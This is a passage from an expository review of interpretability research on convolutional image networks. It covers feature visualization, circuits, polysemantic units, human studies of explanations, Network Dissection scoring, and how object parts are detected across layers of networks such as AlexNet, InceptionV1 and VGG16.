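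"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also tests whether the network recognises the same part across different photographs. For example, it covers the left eye in five photographs of dogs and compares which of a layer's values rise and fall. In layer 5, the last convolutional layer, the measure of disagreement between photographs was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random regions. In layer 7, a fully connected layer, it was about 0.069 for the parts and 0.073 for random regions. This suggests that covering a dog part has a consistent effect on layer 5 that is no longer distinctive in layer 7, although five photographs are a small sample.

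### Generating an image

A reconstruction always starts from an existing photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to increase a unit's response. For unit $k$, they look for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\sum_p a_k(p; x) - \lambda R(x)\Big]$$

where $a_k(p; x)$ is the unit's response to image $x$ at position $p$, and $R$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for images that look unnatural. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the response with respect to every pixel, and each step moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises it.

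The receptive field limits these images too. If the objective includes only one position, its derivative is zero at pixels outside that position's field, so a pattern develops only inside it. If the objective sums over all positions, patterns develop across the whole image, each limited by the field of its own position. In early layers, the result looks like a wall of tiles, and only the size of the repeated pattern, not the size of the image, gives information about the unit.

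Without a constraint such as a penalty, the procedure produces fine, meaningless noise that excites the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but they suspect strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the derivative. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in effective receptive fields. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

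Researchers have tried many constraints, known as regularisers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several to make the images more recognisable. One approach penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, but this suppresses real edges along with the noise. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third approach uses another model that has learned what photographs look like. This produces the most realistic images, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the other model.

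Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimising an image to activate a unit separates what causes the unit's response from what merely occurs alongside it. A single optimised image can still be misleading. For one unit in InceptionV1, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised several images together, favouring differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

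### From edges to objects

One can look at the first layer's filters directly, and most networks trained on photographs have filters there for edges and colour contrasts. Zeiler and Fergus describe units in layer 2 that respond to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and units in layer 3 that respond to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 has units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 has units for entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

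InceptionV1 has nine blocks of parallel filters, named 3a to 5b. The table combines descriptions from the appendix to *Feature Visualization* with each block's theoretical receptive field, calculated along the widest path, through the 5×5 filters.

| Block | Widest field (pixels) | What the generated images contain |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | 59 | textures, repeated like tiles |
| 3b | 91 | more complex but still local textures |
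| 4a | 171 | dog eyes, lettering, rivets |
| 4b | 235 | billiard balls, trees in front of sky |
| 4c | 299 | wheels, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 363 | dog snouts, snake heads |
| 4e | 427 | turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | 587 | balls, candles, traffic lights |
| 5b | 715 | collages with few clear subjects |

The early rows fit the geometric explanation. Some units in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that size would be about 120 pixels wide, too wide for the layer's 91-pixel receptive field, so these units can respond only to an arc. Eyes and other parts appear in 4a, where the field is nearly twice as wide.

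From 4b on, the widest theoretical receptive field is larger than the usual 224-pixel image, yet the content keeps changing. For example, many units don't distinguish particular species until 4e. The size of the theoretical field alone doesn't easily explain this. The effective field may still be growing, or the change may come from the added computation or the class labels. The objects also don't become steadily clearer with depth. Some units in 4e still detect textures, such as those of ice cream and cauliflower, and by 5b most units no longer seem to match any particular idea.

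### A car detector made of wheels and windows

A generated image shows a unit's preferred pattern but doesn't explain how the network detects it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looks for that explanation in the weights between units. It calls a group of units and the connections between them a circuit. In one example, a unit in layer 4c detects cars using units in earlier layers that respond to wheels and car windows.

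Leaving aside some intermediate steps within the block, the car unit's response at position $p$ is

$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_k \sum_{\delta} w_k(\delta)\, a_k(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the units in the layer below, and $\delta$ over the positions in the filter's window. Each input unit has its own grid of weights $w_k(\delta)$, so the same input can count for more in one place than in another. The large positive weights for car windows are at the top of the grid and those for wheels are at the bottom, so the response is highest where car windows lie above wheels. An upside-down car contains the same parts, but in places where they should contribute less.

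The jump between adjacent positions is 16 pixels in these blocks, so the top and bottom rows of a filter 5 positions high are 64 pixels apart. The filter widens the largest receptive field by the same amount, from 235 pixels in 4b to 299 in 4c. The layer below supplies maps of where the wheels are, so the car unit doesn't have to find them in the pixels. Its wider field lets it compare those maps at more distant positions.

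Olah and colleagues found a similar use of position in dog heads. Across three layers, the network has separate sets of units for heads facing left and right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit combines both and responds to a head facing either way. Another kind of unit responds to a head joined to a neck, and a head excites it only on the correct side of the neck. These circuits are evidence that at least some of the network's units encode how parts fit together, rather than responding to fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement.

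The evidence comes from a few examples the researchers chose from one network. They also report curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they call their evidence that different networks learn the same circuits anecdotal.

### Units with several meanings

In the block after the car detector, the network spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs, and no unit detects cars as cleanly. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

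Some units, known as polysemantic units, respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so these don't seem to share a hidden feature. A researcher who saw only one image could have mistaken the unit for a cat detector. Polysemantic units also make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

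A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for separate meanings in such mixtures. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's responses as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. If $a$ is the vector of all unit responses at one position, the autoencoder computes feature values $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$f = \max(0, Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = Vf + c$$

Training adjusts $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most feature values to zero. There are usually more features than units in the layer. Ideally, one feature would represent the pattern that cars produce across the dog units, and others would represent the patterns that dogs produce.

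An autoencoder that works on one position at a time combines only units that share that position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. It could separate a wheel from other things mixed into the same units, but it couldn't recover a whole car from a layer whose fields are too small to contain one. As with linear classifiers, proving that the network uses each feature requires an intervention, because an accurate reconstruction isn't enough. Researchers also still have to name the features, usually from the same kinds of pictures.

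### Can people predict a unit's response?

A picture that explains a unit should help people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on units from many layers of InceptionV1. Participants studied images that excited a unit strongly or hardly at all, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time after studying generated images, 92% after studying ordinary photographs, and close to the 50% expected by chance without any examples. Photographs were more helpful in most layers, and experts did no better than laypeople.

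This was an easy test, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. A harder test is to identify which region of a photograph matters to the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. They were right in 67% of cases with generated images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right in 63% of cases.

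People can learn from these images what sort of photograph activates a unit, but little about which part of the photograph activates it. This is a serious weakness when the images are used to support claims about parts. A unit whose pictures all show dog heads may depend on the whole head or only on the snout, and most participants could not reliably tell such cases apart. Some of the difficulty may come from the square's fixed size and shape, which could not exactly match the important region.

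*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier test with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the networks was easier to interpret in this way than GoogLeNet, from 2014. They included a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that was harder to interpret than GoogLeNet. Generated images were clearer for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, but photographs were still far more helpful. With photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time across the networks, but much less often when the two choices were less extreme.

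### Pictures that mislead

A generated image can be unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit around a unit that detects feathers, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during optimisation. The circuit passes on the feather unit's response to photographs, but switches to a different unit for synthetic images, such as one that detects doughnuts. Optimising the circuit's output then produces an image of a doughnut, although the output still responds to feathers in photographs. When they did this to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

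In a second experiment, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. This version needs no classifier, because optimisation drives responses far above any that photographs produce. Extra filters stay inactive at normal response levels and dominate at extreme ones.

Both tricks require access to the network, and nobody suspects that anyone tampered with InceptionV1. More troublingly, Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks process generated images largely along different paths from photographs. They had reasoned that an image generated to show what a cat unit detects should, if accurate, activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. Olah and colleagues argue that the method establishes a cause, because the patterns in a generated image do raise the unit's response. But the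 patterns do so under conditions that photographs may never create.

The case for curve detectors is stronger than for most other units. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and checked that the units responded only near the expected angle. When they rotated photographs, one unit stopped responding as the unit for the next angle started. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set new weights by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. *Curve Detectors* adds that the units respond at only about 10% of positions and largely ignore brightness, colour and texture. Several of these checks take much more work for high-level units such as dog heads.

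### Naming the units in a layer

A few selected pictures can't show how common each kind of unit is at each depth. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* made an early attempt to count the units of each kind. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most, named what the regions had in common and marked those that didn't fit. They also sorted each name into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of units had a name that fitted more than 75% of their regions, and the paper counted only those units.

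Among the remaining units, those for simple elements and colours were more common in pool1 and pool2, and those for objects and scenes were more common in conv4 and pool5. The copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet had more units for object parts, with a peak around conv4, while the copy trained on Places had more units for whole objects, although its training labels named only scenes. Measured field sizes hardly differ between the two copies, so they can't explain this difference.

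The counts support the progression across layers, but they cover only the strongest responses. If all 60 regions contain wheels, a worker will reasonably write "wheel", even if the unit ignores most other wheels or responds more weakly to plates and clocks. To find such errors, researchers need images in which every wheel is outlined, so they can compare the outlines with the unit's whole feature map.

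## Which layers contain units that match parts and objects?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison by scoring every unit in a layer against every concept in Broden. In the networks tested, early layers have more units for colours and textures, and late layers have more for objects. Few units in any layer match object parts, and the layer with the most depends on the network and the counting method.

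### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The researchers built Broden by merging five datasets that already had labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures. A program then gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, dropped labels with fewer than ten examples and ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", so Broden can't be used to test whether a unit responds more to left legs than to right ones. Broden has 1,197 concepts. The counts for its six categories add up to more than that, presumably because some words belong to several categories.

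The method runs all these images through the network and finds, for each unit $k$, the threshold $T_k$ that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. AlexNet's conv5 has a grid of 13 by 13 positions, so this is less than one position per image on average. Next, the method enlarges each feature map to the size of the label outlines. It centres every position on its receptive field and fills the pixels in between with intermediate values. The pixels above $T_k$ form a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, and the pixels labeled with concept $c$ form another mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two masks divided by the area they cover together, summed over the dataset:

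$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with labels from the same category as $c$. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. To compare layers, the method counts the distinct concepts that have at least one detector, so ten wheel detectors count once.

An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a dataset has two million pixels, a unit's mask covers 10,000 of them and wheels cover 15,000. An overlap of 1,000 pixels gives an IoU of 1,000 / 24,000, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a wheel detector although 90% of its mask lies elsewhere. This is still far above chance, since a mask placed at random would overlap the wheels by about 75 pixels and score 0.003. Zhou and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

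The fixed threshold limits how high a unit can score on common concepts. If a concept covers a share $q$ of all pixels, and $q$ is larger than 0.5%, even a unit that responds to nothing else can score at most $0.005/q$. The 11 colours together cover all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9% and has a maximum score of 0.055. No unit can pass as a detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. The method may therefore miss colour detectors in early layers that a person would recognise immediately.

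### Counts for AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues compared the automatic labels with descriptions written by people, for an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes of Places. Workers described each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and a second group judged whether each description was valid. The table counts the units whose descriptions the second group accepted, so the counts don't depend on IoU.

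| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

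The layers differ in size, so shares are more informative than counts. Colour units fall from 38% of units in conv1 to 5% in conv5, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. The share of part units also rises, from 3% in conv3 to 4% in conv4 and 6% in conv5. Their count seems to peak in conv4, but there are so few part units that a difference of one or two between layers means little.

Conv1 and conv2 have no part units, which fits the geometric explanation, since a receptive field in conv2 is at most 51 pixels wide. The 22 object units in conv2 fit it less well. A field of that size can hold a small or distant object, but some of these units may respond to a colour or texture typical of an object. When raters checked the descriptions again, 68% of their votes for conv2's object units were positive, compared with 90% for conv5's.

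The automatic labels were less convincing than the human ones, especially in early layers. Raters accepted 37% of them in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Some disagreements were about the kind of concept. For example, people labelled one conv4 unit a window detector, while Network Dissection labelled it a detector of chequered texture. Broden also lacks good names for many of the simple patterns that early units detect, so a low count in conv1 partly reflects Broden's vocabulary.

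The human descriptions come from the crowd experiment in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about this network. In that experiment, part units were most common around conv4 in the ImageNet network, which gives some support to the idea that parts belong to the middle layers. The results from the Places network don't support it.

### Deeper networks

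In 2020, Bau and colleagues examined all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 trained on Places. They replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network that labels every pixel, and lowered the activation threshold so that each unit's response exceeded it at 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. The number of object classes with a detector was highest in the last layer, conv5_3, while the number of parts with a detector was highest two layers earlier.

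| Distinct concepts with a detector | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Object parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

Both layers have 512 units and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so neither the number of units nor the resolution can explain why the number of object classes almost doubles. The increase could come from the theoretical receptive field, which grows from 132 to 196 pixels between the layers, or from the two additional rounds of filtering.

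The figures for parts need more caution. The researchers counted nameable parts such as heads, but they also split each of the 335 object classes into four halves (top, bottom, left and right) and counted each half as a part. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part classes. A unit that responds to the top half of a bed therefore counts as a part detector, although few people would call that region a part. The segmentation model is also imprecise, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. The drop from 25 to 22 parts is weak evidence that parts peak earlier than objects, though the gain in object classes is large enough to take seriously.

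Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places. In the last convolutional layer, they found the most distinct concepts in ResNet-152, followed by DenseNet-161 (in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones), VGG16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They conclude that greater depth encourages more complex concepts. However, these networks also differ in width, and ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has eight times as many units as AlexNet's. Relative to the number of units, VGG16 had the most distinct concepts.

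When the researchers widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units without changing the filter size, many more concepts gained a detector. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that detecting more would not help it recognise scenes.

### Small parts on a coarse grid

In conv5, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but their receptive fields are 163 pixels wide and overlap by 147. A small part of an object therefore lies in the fields of many positions, and several of them may respond to it. Suppose a unit responds to an 8-by-8-pixel door handle at 3 by 3 positions. After enlargement, the mask covers roughly 48 by 48 pixels. Even if the whole handle lies inside it, the IoU is

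$$\frac{8 \times 8}{48 \times 48} = \frac{64}{2304} \approx 0.03$$

and Network Dissection doesn't count the unit as a handle detector. To reach 0.04, a square part must be at least a fifth as wide as the mask, which is 9.6 pixels here. In conv1, where positions are 4 pixels apart, a response at 3 by 3 positions covers 12 by 12 pixels, and the same handle would score 0.44. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, where positions are 32 pixels apart, the part would have to be at least 19 pixels wide.

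The unit may even get the wrong label. If the 48-by-48 mask lies entirely inside a car that covers 150 by 100 pixels, its IoU with the car in that photograph is 2,304 / 15,000, or 0.15. The score for the whole dataset would be lower, because some cars have no visible handle, but it could still exceed 0.04. Network Dissection would then label the unit a car detector, even though it detects handles.

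These calculations show that the score can miss small parts, but not how often it does. AlexNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5 all use the same grid, so the limit can't explain differences between them unless responses spread more widely in one layer than in another. It also can't explain why people, who didn't use IoU, found only 16 part units in conv5.

Human naming has a different weakness, because people who see only the images that excite a unit most can't check whether a name also fits images that the unit ignores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. In one example, a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" fits the images that excite it just as well as "pet" does, but the IoU is 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". IoU was one of only five measures whose scores fell reliably when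 the researchers made a correct concept too narrow or too broad.

The same problem affects parts, because a photograph of a wheel usually shows a car as well. A worker who labels a wheel unit "car" has chosen a name that fits every example. Some of the 114 object units in AlexNet's conv5 may therefore respond to only part of an object.

### Counting after a rotation

The number of detectors in a layer also depends on how the network distributes information over its units. Bau and colleagues used the random rotation of AlexNet's conv5 to test a 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If so, the rotation should have left about as many detectors as before, but it removed 80% of the distinct concepts, and partial rotations had a smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each for networks trained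 on Places and ImageNet, and the number of distinct concepts fell in both.

Rotating a layer's channels mixes the values at each position without mixing positions, so it changes the number of detectors but not the receptive field, and it barely affects accuracy. If conv5 has more object detectors than conv3, it may therefore contain more usable information about objects, or it may only align that information better with single units.

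Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet while raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its representation more easily as it learns, but they didn't test this directly.

The rotation test shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that units are the best directions available. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learned directions from unlabeled images, then named them using Network Dissection. These directions often matched concepts substantially better than those found by two standard methods, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation.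 A layer with few units that detect concepts could therefore have many learned directions that do.

### The effect of the training task

Networks with the same architecture can have very different detectors. Among the versions of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues compared, the one trained on Places had detectors for the most distinct concepts in conv5, while those trained without human labels had mostly texture detectors. The few object detectors in those networks may have helped with the training task. For example, a network trained to match images with sounds had detectors for people and cars, which make recognisable noises. Texture detectors dominated in a network trained to colour in grey photographs, perhaps because recognising textures may be enough for that task.

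Training a network to recognise scenes can teach it to detect objects, even without object labels, because objects help identify scenes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* removed labeled objects and surfaces from photographs one at a time, each time removing the one that mattered least to the classification, until the network no longer recognised the scene. Beds were among the last things left in 87% of bedrooms, paintings in 81% of art galleries and bookcases in 96% of bookstores. ImageNet's classes are mostly objects, and parts could help identify them in the same way. That would explain why the ImageNet network has more part units, but neither experiment tests it.

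Training details also affect what units detect. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, which switches off random units during training. This network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version, although its accuracy was only 0.8 percentage points lower.

They also took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 still detected the same concept and 117 changed. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the units that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour, and only 13 to a similar kind of object. Training seems to have reused visual patterns whether or not the old and new concepts were related in meaning.

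Units do not learn concepts in the order in which those concepts appear across layers. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps, and Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units there became texture detectors first. Some units did switch from one object to another, including one that detected roads before it detected cars.

### Newer labelling methods

Network Dissection gives each unit one name from a fixed list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes later methods that relax this restriction. *Compositional Explanations* allows combinations such as "cat or dog", which suit units that respond to several unrelated things. MILAN trains a small network to describe in words the images that activate a unit most, and *Linear Explanations* gives each concept a weight.

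Combinations of concepts are hard to search because their number grows quickly with each added concept. Most methods use beam search, which extends only the few best candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that beam search can miss the best combination and proposes an algorithm that always finds it.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed the need for human outlines. The user lists any concepts, including parts, and a segmentation model outlines them. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, they divided each unit's responses into five ranges and looked for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched each range. For the strongest responses, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Automatic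 outlines therefore seem good enough for this purpose, but the overlap is small in both cases, even when concepts can be combined.

Other methods do not use outlines. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each word in a long list fits each photograph. It then labels each unit with the word that best fits the photographs that activate it. In early ResNet layers it correctly identified several colour units, but it sometimes named an object that often appears with a simple pattern instead of the pattern itself, which makes an early layer seem more advanced than it is.

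Such methods reduce the work of labelling but discard evidence about parts. *LINE* (2026), which has a language model propose and refine names, reduces each feature map to a single number per image. That number can be high for photographs of cars whether the unit responds to the wheels or to the whole car. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also uses a single number, but it adds similar images that barely excite the unit. If those images showed cars with hidden wheels, they would suggest that the unit responds to wheels. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead crop each photograph to the region that contributes to the unit's response before passing it to CLIP.

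In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to five layers of a ResNet-50 and found the familiar order, with colours most prominent in the first layer, textures and materials in the middle and objects towards the end. In each layer, they kept only units whose label fitted better than the layer's average, so the result shows how the mix of concepts changes with depth, but not which layers have more interpretable units.

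Dorszewski and colleagues also labelled units in four vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from all of them in its first layer, so its early layers aren't restricted to small receptive fields. Yet colours dominated the first layer too, and objects, animals and plants became common only in later layers. They suggest that complex concepts may need several nonlinear steps, whatever the receptive field. Their result doesn't rule out a role for the receptive field, because a transformer's first layer may still rely mostly on nearby patches. Their categories also don't include object parts, so the comparison can't show whether parts come before whole objects in either kind of network.

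## Are object parts held by single units or by many together?

Network Dissection gives each unit one name, so it can miss a part that several units detect together. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari instead took 105 labelled parts, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's saddle, and searched each layer of an AlexNet for the unit or group of units that detected each part best. On average, groups did better than single units. Two other methods, one based on clustering and one on learned weights, led to the same result. But some parts depend mostly on one unit. For people's heads, no group of units in conv5 did better than the best single unit.

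### From receptive fields to part boxes

The AlexNet was trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, whose photographs have a box around each object. Gonzalez-Garcia and his co-authors cut out each object, stretched it to the network's input size and found local peaks in every feature map. Each peak counted as a detection, with the response strength as its confidence and the receptive field at that position as its box. A detection was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the part's labelled box.

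A conv5 unit can hardly pass this test for a small part. Its receptive field is 163 pixels wide, so a square part of width $w$ that lies entirely inside the field passes only if

$$\frac{w^2}{163^2} \ge 0.4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \ge 103 \text{ pixels}$$

That is almost half the width of the 227-pixel input. An ear 40 pixels wide would have an IoU of 0.06, no matter how reliably the unit responded to it. With the uncorrected fields, the experiment found only large parts in conv5, such as cow torsos and bottle bodies.

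The researchers therefore trained a correction for every pair of unit and part. It predicts the position, width and height of the part's box from eleven numbers $\gamma$: the two coordinates of the peak and the nine responses in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around it. For each of the four predictions, the weights $w$ minimise

$$\sum_n a_n\,(t_n - w \cdot \gamma_n)^2$$

where $t_n$ is the correct value for example $n$ and $a_n$ is the unit's response, so strong responses count more. If a unit always responds to the same spot on a cat's ear, the correction can learn where the rest of the ear lies.

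The score for each part is its average precision. All detections are ranked by confidence, and the share of correct ones is averaged as the list grows to include more of the parts. A perfect detector scores 100. The best single units in conv5 had a mean score of 19.0 with the correction and 6.1 without it.

The correction can also overstate how well a unit detects a part. Conv1 units have receptive fields of only 11 pixels and scored zero for horse torsos without the correction, but the best one scored 48.7 with it. Each object fills its cut-out, so the torso is in roughly the same place every time, and a formula that includes the peak's coordinates can probably predict the box even if the unit doesn't detect torsos. For large parts, the improvement from conv1 to conv5 is therefore more informative than the score itself.

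The researchers combined units by pooling the units' detections. A layer of 256 units has far too many combinations to try them all, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 random selections of units, then mixed and slightly altered the better ones over 100 rounds.

### Scores by layer and by part

The first two rows of the table average over all 105 parts. The other rows give the score of the best combination for a single part.

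| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single unit, mean | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Best combination, mean | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Horse torso | 49.6 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.9 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |
| Cat's head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Cat's eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

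Combining units helped most in conv5, where the average combination had 19 units, 57% of which were not among the best individual units for the part. Taking the same number of top units gave a mean of 18.8, slightly worse than a single unit, because the top units tended to detect the same examples. The algorithm instead chose units that complemented each other, for instance by detecting wheels of different sizes. Pooling the detections of all 256 units gave 9.2, since most units added false detections.

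Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerged if its best combination of units in conv5 scored above 30, which they call a generous threshold. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerged, even though the test used images from the network's own training set and ignored everything outside the object. For 71 parts, the combination found more than half of the examples. Many more than 34 parts therefore have units that respond to them, but those units also respond to many other things.

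Larger parts had higher detection scores, with a correlation of 0.7 between score and size relative to the object. The main exceptions were people's heads and the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes, which scored around 60 despite covering only about a fifth of the object. These parts are also important for recognition. When the researchers blacked out one part at a time, the drop in the score for the object's class had a correlation of 0.65 with the part's detection score. It had a correlation of 0.87 with the part's size, partly because blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture. The effects of size and usefulness for recognition therefore can't be separated in most of the data, but the high scores for heads and wheels suggest that usefulness matters too.

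### Units that people recognise as part detectors

These scores leave out parts that have no label in the dataset, such as a car's door handle. In a second experiment, two expert annotators examined all 256 conv5 units for 16 kinds of object. For each unit and kind of object, they saw the ten images that produced the strongest responses, with the responding areas highlighted, and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing.

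For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the units (18 of 256) responded consistently to a part of that object. Another 3% responded to backgrounds such as grass, and 10% to other things, mostly colours and textures but also pieces of parts or several parts together. The annotators found no consistent pattern for 78%. A unit can seem to detect different things in different kinds of object. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

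The annotators recognised units for 59 of the 105 labelled parts, while 34 parts passed the detection test. The annotators' test was easier to pass because they saw only each unit's strongest responses.

Part detectors are much more common among the units that the network relies on most. The researchers switched off one unit at a time and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. For each kind of object, only about nine units stood out clearly, and 40% of these responded to a part. Another 30% responded to other recognisable things, mostly pieces or groups of parts. Switching off the nine together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while switching off all the others lowered it by only 28.8. The researchers suspect that earlier authors overestimated the number of part detectors because these few units are often the ones that stand out in visualisations.

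### Finding parts by clustering

A part may correspond to a pattern of responses across the whole layer, with no unit or small group of units that responds to it alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such patterns in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, using photographs of six kinds of vehicle and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. At each position in a layer, the responses of all the units form a vector, with 512 numbers in the case of pool4. They scaled each vector to length 1, so that only the proportions between the units mattered, and sorted the vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm. K-means looks for cluster centres $\mu_v$ that minimise

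$$\sum_p \min_v \lVert f_p - \mu_v \rVert^2$$

where $f_p$ is the vector at position $p$. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors and repeats. The algorithm doesn't know which parts exist or where in the image each vector comes from.

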